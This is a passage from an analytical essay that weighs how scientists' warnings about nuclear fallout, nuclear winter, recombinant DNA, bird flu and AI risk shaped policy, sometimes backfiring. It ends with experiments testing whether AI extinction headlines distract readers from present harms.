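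Defenders of testing, such as the physicist Edward Teller, replied that fallout added very little to anyone's risk of cancer. That could be true even if Pauling was right. If fallout gave each person an extra one in 100,000 chance of dying of cancer, to use an invented figure, hardly anyone would worry about it, but it would cause 30,000 deaths in a world of three billion people.

Scientists and volunteers in St Louis made the danger easier to see by measuring contamination in children's teeth, so people did not have to trust a forecast to be alarmed. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests, behaves like calcium, so it passed from grass to cows' milk to children's bones and teeth. From December 1958 the organisers asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth, and eventually collected about 300,000. The first results, published in *Science* in 1961, showed strontium-90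 increasing in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. In August 1963 they signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. President Kennedy said in a televised speech that the treaty would reduce tension, protect people from fallout, help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and limit the arms race. He spoke of children with cancer in their bones, so the scientists' warnings had reached him.

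But fallout was only one of the four reasons, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before. Kennedy also worried that public support was too weak to win Senate approval, so he worked with campaigners to increase it. In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) credit Pugwash with vital background work on the treaty, though they are sympathetic sources, since Bronson ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The warnings probably did the most to create demand for a ban, while private discussions and the missile crisis helped turn that demand into a treaty.

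The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections were needed to detect cheating. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and the number of warheads worldwide roughly doubled by 1986. Fallout declined, and so did the protest movement. People had demanded an end to the harm they could see, and governments could satisfy them without slowing the arms race. A campaign about a visible harm from AI, such as fraud with faked voices, could likewise win a useful law that does not reduce the danger of losing control of AI.

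Pugwash also worked on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy had predicted that perhaps 25 countries would have them by the end of the 1970s, but only ten have built any, and one of them, South Africa, later gave its weapons up. The treaty partly explains this, but many countries also relied on American protection or came under pressure from a superpower that did not want its allies to have their own bombs.

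### Nuclear winter

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan, famous for his television series *Cosmos*, and four colleagues described a danger that earlier studies of nuclear war had missed. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight for months. Temperatures would plummet, crops would fail, and people far from the fighting could starve. Sagan announced the findings in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, before the scientific paper appeared.

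This brought the theory enormous attention. Sagan debated it before Congress in 1984, and according to Smithsonian Magazine, the pope later invited him to discuss it. Congress ordered the Department of Defense to review the research. In its 1985 reply, the department accepted that the danger might be real and used it to defend existing policy. It wrote that nuclear winter strengthened the case for its policy of preventing nuclear war. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) also quotes the department's warning against lowering "our standards for deterrence" in the hope that fear of the climate effects would restrain Moscow.

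President Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in a 1985 newspaper interview, comparing it to a volcanic eruption that had once brought snow in July. The journalist Andrew Revkin told The World (2016) that Reagan "talked about it a little bit", whereas the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev "embraced" it. In 1988 Gorbachev told Reagan that Sagan was a major influence on ending the spread of nuclear weapons. Gorbachev told Salon (2000) that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us".

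Both statements came after the main decisions, and politicians tend to give honourable reasons for what they did. The Soviet government also used the theory as propaganda. Still, Gorbachev said much the same thing twice, twelve years apart, the second time long after leaving office. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who advised Soviet scientists on arms control, told Retro Report that by Gorbachev's own account the theory had increased his concern about nuclear war. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, disputes historians' tendency to dismiss the theory's political effect and finds that it mattered in both countries. Beard and Bronson go further and credit the work with helping to inspire the Soviet pause in nuclear tests in 1985. Gorbachev's statements are evidence that the theory influenced his thinking, but they do not link it to any particular decision.

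As the theory became more famous, the science behind it became less certain. Some researchers using more detailed global models predicted a much milder "nuclear autumn". Interest revived in 2007, when a group of scientists calculated that even a war between India and Pakistan could disrupt the climate worldwide. But a later study at Los Alamos National Laboratory found that the effect would be negligible. Scouras and colleagues think governments lost interest mainly because the Cold War ended, but also because there was no practical remedy and the scientists had mixed research with politics.

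Sagan damaged his credibility in 1991 by warning that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming across much of Asia. The smoke did not rise high enough to do so. Any influence the nuclear winter theory had on Gorbachev came before this. The mistake made it easier for later officials to dismiss nuclear winter, even though a failed prediction about oil fires does not settle what would happen if whole cities burned.

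### The freeze movement and the fall in warheads

In 1980 the American arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal, known as the "freeze", was easy to understand and did not require people to decide which side was ahead in the arms race. In June 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York, and that November voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states that held referendums. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983. President Reagan opposed the movement and won 49 states in the 1984 presidential election, and the two countries never agreed to a freeze.

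The outcome was in one sense better than a freeze, because arsenals shrank. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated 2,692 missiles, and further agreements followed in 1991. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the number of warheads fell from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, a drop of 83%. Most of the cuts came in the 1990s, long after the protests had ended.

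The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *The Struggle Against the Bomb* that public movements deserve much of the credit. In his account, leaders rarely wanted to disarm, but they feared voters and worried about opinion abroad. In April 1982, as the freeze was gaining support in Congress, Reagan said publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The previous year, his government had offered to give up its planned medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Reagan's advisers wanted to calm protesters in Europe, and some expected Moscow to refuse. When Gorbachev accepted similar terms in 1987, it was hard for the United States to withdraw the offer.

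This is good evidence that protest influenced what Western governments proposed, but protest did not determine whether they acted on those proposals. NATO began installing the missiles in late 1983 despite some of the largest demonstrations in European history, and removed them only after a new Soviet leader made a deal possible.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista explains part of the change in Soviet policy. Western scientists had spent years discussing arms control with Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and elsewhere. Soviet power was so centralised that an adviser who persuaded the leader could change policy quickly, whereas in Washington it was easier to be heard but harder to get a decision. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov became one of Gorbachev's advisers, and Spencer, in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, credits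 him with moving Soviet policy towards disarmament.

The private channel produced results that protest could not. In 1986 Soviet scientists let an American environmental group install seismometers near the main Soviet test site, which showed that Moscow might accept foreign monitoring. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, argued publicly in Moscow that the Soviet Union should stop making missile cuts depend on limits to Reagan's planned missile shield. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped that condition for medium-range missiles, though other advisers had also recommended this.

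Luck also mattered. In von Hippel and Kurokawa's *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), von Hippel recalls that his group had never heard of Gorbachev and did not know whether Velikhov and the other Soviet scientists had any influence. The group found out after Gorbachev took power in 1985. Years of similar conversations might have achieved little if someone else had become leader.

Other scholars think both accounts give too much credit to outsiders. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, for example, emphasise the decline of the Soviet economy. The Soviet Union may have spent 15 to 20% of its output on its armed forces, compared with about 6% in the United States, and its economy was falling further behind. This gave any Soviet leader a strong reason to end the arms race. Cuts were possible partly because both sides had far more warheads than they needed to deter an attack.

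Economic decline explains the timing of the cuts less well, because the Soviet economy had been stagnating since the 1970s and earlier leaders had not accepted deep cuts or foreign inspectors. Economic decline and the end of the Cold War probably account for most of the fall in warheads. Scientists influenced when the cuts began and how each side could verify them, and protest made it hard for Western leaders to reject Soviet offers.

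Much of this progress is now in doubt. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that no agreement has replaced it. The total number of warheads is still falling, but only because the two countries are dismantling old ones. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts 9,745 warheads available for use, 473 more than in 2017, the low point.

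In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders repeated Reagan's sentence about nuclear war in a joint declaration. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms-control talks. All three governments publicly accept the scientists' main point but are modernising their weapons.

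The number of warheads is also an imperfect measure of the risk. A few hundred warheads could kill tens of millions of people, and a false alarm could start a war whether a country has 4,000 or 30,000. Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 estimate that there was a 61% chance of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011, but they accept that nobody may ever know the true figure.

### Asilomar

Biologists achieved restraint much faster. In the early 1970s they learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and persuaded him to stop.

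In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until an international meeting had discussed the dangers. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. Some biologists disagreed, but as far as anyone knows they all complied.

About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with some lawyers and officials. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* notes that the organisers also selected twelve journalists, possibly because they feared accusations of a cover-up so soon after Watergate. The participants agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter rules for those they estimated to be more dangerous. Riskier work would require sealed laboratories and weakened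 bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would not do the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar, detailed guidelines that the researchers it funded had to follow.

A small group could get a whole field to pause because few laboratories had the necessary skills, and their members knew each other and read the same journals. A scientist who broke the pause would have struggled to publish the results and might have lost funding. The pause also caused little disruption because it covered only some experiments, was expected to end, and came before anyone was selling products made with the technique. Most importantly, the scientists could propose a remedy that let them continue working.

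AI companies have no equivalent of the NIH, because they raise most of their own money. Their researchers could still agree on a narrow rule, such as not running a certain type of experiment until they can contain it safely. Agreeing to stop building more capable models would be much harder, because their employers expect to make money from those models.

Critics of Asilomar object that its organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory accidents, which biologists felt able to handle. The omission of weapons was serious, because in the 1970s the Soviet government secretly began a large programme to use the new genetic methods for biological warfare. The pause restrained only people who were already worried about safety, not those most likely to do harm. Senator Edward Kennedy also complained that scientists had made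 public policy in private.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier genetic experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months. A panel of local residents without expertise in the field studied the evidence, then recommended allowing the work with a few precautions beyond the federal ones. Involving the public did not lead to the ban that many biologists had feared.

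The dangers turned out to be smaller than scientists had feared, and the NIH began to relax its rules in 1979. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, came to regret signing the 1974 letter. Berg said in 2007 that scientists had overestimated the risks but had been right to be careful when they had no data. That defence is reasonable because the pause lasted less than a year. But since the risks were overestimated, Asilomar is better evidence that scientists can restrain themselves than that their restraint prevented a disaster.

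### The bird-flu pause

Virologists tried something similar in 2012. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Critics feared that the altered viruses could escape or that terrorists could copy the methods. In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that journals leave key details out of the teams' papers.

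In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days. They said they wanted time to explain its benefits to the public and to let governments and other organisations discuss it. The advisory board changed its mind in March 2012, and the journals published both studies in full. The pause lasted until January 2013, when the researchers resumed their work in countries that had decided on safety conditions.

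The researchers could stop without losing much because they had already finished the main experiments. They were responding to public criticism, whereas Berg and his colleagues had acted before most people had heard of recombinant DNA. The US government imposed a stricter pause in October 2014, when it stopped funding experiments that might make flu and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. A few months earlier, staff at federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox. As Kingdon's theory predicts, the accidents gave officials a reason to act on a proposal critics had been making for years. The government lifted its pause in 2017 and introduced a special review for such experiments.

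### Private advice, peers and the public

In none of these cases did scientists rely on one audience throughout, but it is possible to judge which one contributed most.

| Decision | Private advice to leaders | Warnings to other scientists | Warnings to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the atomic bomb, 1945 | Failed, because better-placed advisers disagreed | Won signatures but no influence | Impossible while the project was secret |
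| Test ban, 1963 | Helped with the terms | Gave the campaign authority | Probably contributed most |
| Arms reductions, 1987–91 | Contributed most among the scientists' efforts, mainly in Moscow | Prepared Soviet advisers with shared ideas | Made it costly for Western leaders to refuse |
| Recombinant DNA rules, 1974–76 | Secondary, although the NIH enforced the rules | Contributed most | Added local rules later |
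| Bird-flu pause, 2012 | Prompted the advice to withhold details | Made the pause possible | Created the pressure for it |

The best audience was usually whoever could change the decision with the least help from others. Biologists could pause their own experiments, so they only needed to convince each other. Gorbachev could change Soviet policy despite much opposition, so a few well-placed advisers could achieve a lot. Kennedy needed 67 votes in the Senate to ratify the test ban, and he needed public support to get them.

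By this standard, private advice to the heads of a few AI companies ought to be worthwhile, and some researchers are well placed to give it. But competition leaves the chief executives less freedom than Gorbachev had. The Franck group's experience also shows the risk of relying on private advice alone. When officials ignored the group in 1945, secrecy prevented the scientists from appealing to anyone else. AI researchers who have signed confidentiality agreements could be in a similar position.

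Private and public warnings also depended on each other. Pugwash grew out of a public manifesto, and Sagan's television fame meant that people who would never have read the paper heard about nuclear winter. Campaigners against testing, in turn, could ask for something achievable because scientists had already worked out how to detect explosions in the atmosphere. Baruch's proposals in 1946 had no comparable preparation behind them. The American and Soviet governments had not even settled who would inspect what, or whether the United States would give up its bombs before or after the inspections began.

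## Cases in which warnings may have increased the danger

In 1939 Leo Szilard urged the US government to look into building an atomic bomb, and in 1945 he petitioned against using it. This is the best-known case in which a warning may have brought a danger closer. Finding people who acted on such warnings is fairly easy, but it is much harder to say what they would have done without them.

### The Einstein–Szilard letter

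In the summer of 1939 Szilard and two other Hungarian refugee physicists, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, feared that Germany would build a bomb using nuclear fission, discovered by German chemists the previous winter. They turned to Albert Einstein, whose name the president would recognise. *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1939) said that uranium might soon become an important source of energy and that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable. It suggested that the government secure a supply of uranium and help pay for faster experiments. It also said that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

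According to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, Roosevelt was at first noncommittal and worried about funding. He changed his mind at breakfast the next day because he thought the United States could not risk letting Hitler alone have such a weapon. He set up a committee, which by November had recommended buying uranium oxide and funding more experiments (Library of Congress, 2020). The committee started with $6,000.

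The Nuclear Museum calls Einstein's letter "vital", and the historian Michael Stoff, writing on the website Not Even Past, credits it with starting the steps that led to the Manhattan Project. OSTI describes Roosevelt's approval as only the first of many decisions. OSTI's more modest view fits the dates better, because the committee achieved little in two years. Meanwhile, scientists in Britain calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of a rare form of uranium. Their findings reached Washington in 1941, and Roosevelt approved a serious effort that October. The British scientists had not needed Einstein's letter to make this calculation, so it would probably have reached Roosevelt anyway.

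The letter therefore probably brought the American bomb forward by months rather than years. Even a few months may have mattered, since the first test took place only four weeks before Japan surrendered. If the bomb had come later, the war might have ended without it, or after an invasion that killed even more people. A nuclear arms race would probably have followed in either case, because Britain and the Soviet Union also had physicists who understood fission.

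Germany never came close to building a bomb. Einstein later said that he would not have signed the 1939 letter if he had known this, but nobody could have known it then, and Germany did have a fission programme. The letter was dangerous because it asked the government to do the same research that made the German programme frightening, whereas Szilard's 1945 petition asked for restraint.

Keeping quiet had risks too. Szilard also persuaded American physicists to stop publishing their work on fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that such papers no longer appeared in the journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one.

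### The al-Qaeda memo

Al-Qaeda left written evidence that its enemies' worries had attracted it to biological weapons. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, sent its military chief a message about them. He wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make. A journalist found the message on a computer bought in Kabul after the American invasion, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* reproduces much of it.

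The memo does not name this enemy, but one candidate is William Cohen, then the US defence secretary. In November 1997 he showed a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, called this claim greatly exaggerated and argued that inflated predictions had aroused interest among "the wrong audiences".

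The programme that followed had a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. A Pakistani microbiologist looked for a dangerous strain of anthrax in Europe, failed to get one and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, worked in Kandahar for a few months until the invasion in late 2001. Leitenberg concluded from captured papers and interrogations that al-Qaeda had probably never obtained a usable strain or begun laboratory work.

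*Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) gives a more alarming account, in which the two men did obtain anthrax strains and only the invasion stopped them. A US presidential commission also judged in 2005 that the programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies had thought, but questioned the reliability of some of the reports behind that judgement. Nobody has shown that al-Qaeda produced a biological weapon, though what it would have achieved with more time is less certain.

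Al-Qaeda would probably have sought weapons of mass destruction without encouragement. Harmouch reports that it paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. Mowatt-Larssen's *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* notes that Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons an Islamic duty in 1998, the year before the memo. George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, traced the group's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests that al-Qaeda may have turned to biological weapons out of frustration with a stalled nuclear programme. The warnings may therefore have influenced al-Qaeda's choice of weapon, but they don't explain its interest in weapons of mass destruction.

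Al-Zawahiri's memo is still the clearest evidence of an attention hazard, because in it a hostile reader explained that the claim that the weapons were easy to make had caught his attention. That claim was also the least accurate part of the warnings. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than al-Qaeda and had also failed with anthrax. Officials could have argued for tighter controls on dangerous strains without saying publicly that an attack would be simple.

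The response to a warning can also create a hazard. In late 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, and the FBI later concluded that the sender worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Within four years the government had committed almost $30 billion to defence against biological attack, and the new research gave more people access to dangerous microbes.

### Nuclear power and coal

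Warnings about nuclear power may have caused harm by leading people to use something more dangerous instead, as warnings about antidepressants may have done. Around 1970 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at a US government nuclear laboratory, warned that thousands more Americans would die of cancer each year if everyone received the radiation dose that the rules allowed. Other scientists publicised weaknesses in reactors' emergency cooling. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima then frightened far more people. When countries built fewer reactors, they often burned more coal, and air pollution from coal kills people even without an accident.

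Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, the climate scientist who testified to the Senate in 1988, estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from 1971 to 2009. They calculated how many people would have died if fossil fuels had supplied the electricity that reactors generated in those years, using figures of about 29 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and less than 0.1 for nuclear power. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing one with coal would cause about 230 more deaths annually. The real number could be several times higher or lower, depending on how clean the coal plant is and how many people live nearby.

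We can't tell from this how many people died because of fear. That depends on how many more reactors utilities would have built if the public had been calmer, and experts disagree about this. American utilities placed their last orders of that era in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, and they had good economic reasons to cancel reactors even without public fear. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the oil crisis of 1973 but much more slowly afterward, and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for a plant that took ten years to build.

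However, fear may also have raised the cost of nuclear plants. Regulators changed safety rules while plants were under construction, and opponents delayed some plants in court. Engineers led by Philip Eash-Gates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 2020 that more than half of the increase in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors, such as supervising workers. Safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings. France also had protests, but it controlled costs better by repeating a few standard designs, and it built more than 50 reactors. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* offers a different, admittedly speculative explanation, which is that a military programme rushed the technology, and that without it civilian reactors would have come later but spread more widely.

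Germany provides a cleaner test because its reactors were already built, so construction costs no longer mattered. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government closed eight reactors and decided to phase out the rest. Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

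Fear of nuclear power therefore caused deaths in Germany, and probably elsewhere, but most of the slowdown in the United States had other causes. Researchers' warnings were not responsible for all of the fear, since an accident prompted the German decision, and some of the warnings also led to safer reactors. The harm depended on what replaced nuclear power, and a campaign against AI could do similar harm if it stopped the most careful companies and left their customers to less careful ones.

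### The origins of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The most serious charge against warnings about AI is that they helped create the companies now racing to build it. Much of this charge concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, describes how Yudkowsky first wanted to hasten superhuman AI and later came to fear it. During that time, he influenced the early AI investments of the billionaire Peter Thiel, inspired a co-founder of DeepMind, and helped connect the company with Thiel.

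DeepMind began in London in 2010. One of its three founders, Shane Legg, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Its early investors included Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky. Google bought the company in 2014.

That purchase helped prompt the founding of OpenAI. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May he told Elon Musk by email that AI was almost certainly unstoppable, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The two men and others launched OpenAI that December, with $1 billion in pledges. Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million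 in 2017.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety. Tallinn led the first investment round, of $124 million. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who also gave money to reduce AI risk, invested about $500 million.

The founders reasoned much as Szilard had in 1939. They thought somebody would build a dangerous technology, so it had better be someone who understood the danger. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Altman credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. He was teasing a critic, and "than anyone else"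 is surely an exaggeration, but the details fit Hagey's account and the documents from 2015. Yudkowsky thinks OpenAI's launch greatly damaged humanity's chances of survival.

The field was small enough for a few people to make a difference. Altman told Bloomberg, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him about it. OpenAI later trained much larger language models than its rivals thought worthwhile. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to catch up.

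Defenders of these companies reply that others would have built advanced AI anyway. Interest in neural networks took off in 2012, when AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs, beat its competitors by a wide margin. Warnings about extinction played no part in this. Google and Facebook were soon hiring the leading researchers, and in 2017 a team at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Google also had its own chatbot before ChatGPT came out, but hadn't released it to the public.

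Another defence is that worried founders made the industry safer. Achiam (2023), an OpenAI researcher who declared a financial interest in the company, called Altman's record on safety "far from perfect" but much better than the likely alternatives. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. The method made later models better behaved, but it also made ChatGPT useful enough to attract many millions of users. Safety teams also depend on their employer's priorities. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, but disbanded the team less than a year later.

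The two sides would have to settle whether the loss of preparation time outweighed the benefit of having worried people in charge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point and that having worried people in charge lowers it by two. The early warnings would then have reduced the risk by a net one point if they brought advanced AI forward by one year, but increased it by a net one point if they brought it forward by three.

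The documents leave little doubt that fear of AI was one reason these companies exist, but they can't show how much sooner advanced AI arrived as a result. A few years seems plausible, since OpenAI's rivals had the same methods but were slower to spend heavily on them. A decade seems implausible because by 2017 several large companies had the money, the researchers and a commercial reason to continue. It is still unclear whether the better safety work made up for the lost time.

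### Fear as a sales pitch

These early warnings mostly reached investors and technologists, but the recent ones reach the general public, and critics say they advertise AI products. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru accuses company leaders of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing the systems' faults. She also accuses them of regulatory capture, which means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

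Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that if people think a technology could end civilisation, investors will pay more for it and customers will trust it with their email. Jones (2026) calls such predictions "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism" in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) call pessimists and enthusiasts "two sides of the same coin" because both believe that autonomous and powerful AI is inevitable.

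In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, researchers denied that their warnings were marketing. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts. Coxon wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt", and added that many executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. Drake Thomas, who still worked at Anthropic, offered to "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. *The AI Apocalypse?* also asked whether Anthropic's employees would give up their shares when the company went public.

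Jones's accusation fails if the warnings are sincere, but Serazio's does not, because Serazio thinks they help sell AI "intentional or not". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) likewise accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who backed him, spoke in good faith, but calls their warnings "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's word for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects Coxon's forecast but still thinks Coxon's posts reveal something about what people at the companies believe. The motive for a warning is also poor evidence of how great the danger is. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) point out in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that the companies' leaders may be trying to fool the public about a technology that really could kill everyone.

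Private documents are the best test of whether the warnings are sincere. If executives invented the warnings for customers, they should sound less worried when writing to each other. Altman's 2015 email is evidence against such invention, because he expressed the worry in private before OpenAI had anything to sell, although he was also trying to win Musk's support. Warnings from people who give up money to speak, and from experts with no stake in the companies, are further evidence of sincerity.

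To find out whether fear helps AI companies make money, researchers could randomly assign business customers to read a product description with or without a warning about extinction, then ask what they would pay. They could also compare orders and share prices in the days after a warning with those on ordinary days, allowing for other news. The evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and the press gave the model far more attention than it would otherwise have had. But attention doesn't necessarily bring revenue, and if warnings frighten voters, the resulting regulation may cost a company more than frightened investors bring in. The test for the charge of regulatory capture is again whether the companies support bills with penalties.

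### What listeners learn from a warning

When warnings made people want a capability, they did so by making it sound possible, powerful or easy to get. Einstein told Roosevelt in a letter that a new kind of bomb was conceivable, Cohen's bag of sugar made anthrax look simple, and the early writing on superintelligence persuaded some rich people that AI would soon matter more than anything else. In each case, the people who reacted had the means to pursue the technology, or thought they did.

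A warning about conduct that everyone already knows about reveals much less. By September 2026 companies had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, so competitors already knew it was valuable. Coxon's accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI were acting irresponsibly was more useful to legislators than to rivals. But Coxon also wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". A general in a country without advanced AI could read this as a reason to acquire it. Researchers can often leave out such claims, or include only as much detail as they need to support the remedy they request. If they discover a specific new way to misuse a model, they can tell the developer privately and wait for a fix before publishing.

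Warning people about conduct they already know of can still encourage it by making it seem universal. This is one explanation for why the American anti-drug campaign apparently failed. If researchers say only that every company is racing, each company has more reason to think that holding back would be pointless. Researchers could reduce this effect by also reporting who would accept limits and on what terms.

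## Experiments on AI risk messages and on scientists who take positions

In most experiments, warnings about AI have made people slightly more concerned. It is much less clear whether the concern lasts or leads to action.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics often complain that extinction warnings distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and faked pornography. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made this complaint in *Scientific American* in 2023, as did a *Nature* editorial the same year.

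*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people that tested whether such narratives draw attention away from present harms. Some participants saw five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so the headlines differed in topic but little in style.

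The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 3,000 from the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed participants' average ratings.

| What participants rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
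| Impact of present harms if they occur (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

These changes are small. An average increase of 0.28 is what you would get if 28 people in 100 moved up one point and the rest didn't change. Hoes and Gilardi also registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, three or four would probably look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, only the two increases in the first row and the +0.18 in the second were still significant.

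The best evidence for the critics is the fall of 0.42 in May, when participants who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they occurred. The fall narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not appear again in June's larger sample. Participants in June also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

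The headlines therefore did little or nothing to reduce concern about present harms. However, the critics also worry about newspaper space, research money and legislators' time, which are limited in a way that concern is not. An editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about biased hiring software, and an experiment on readers can't detect that. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

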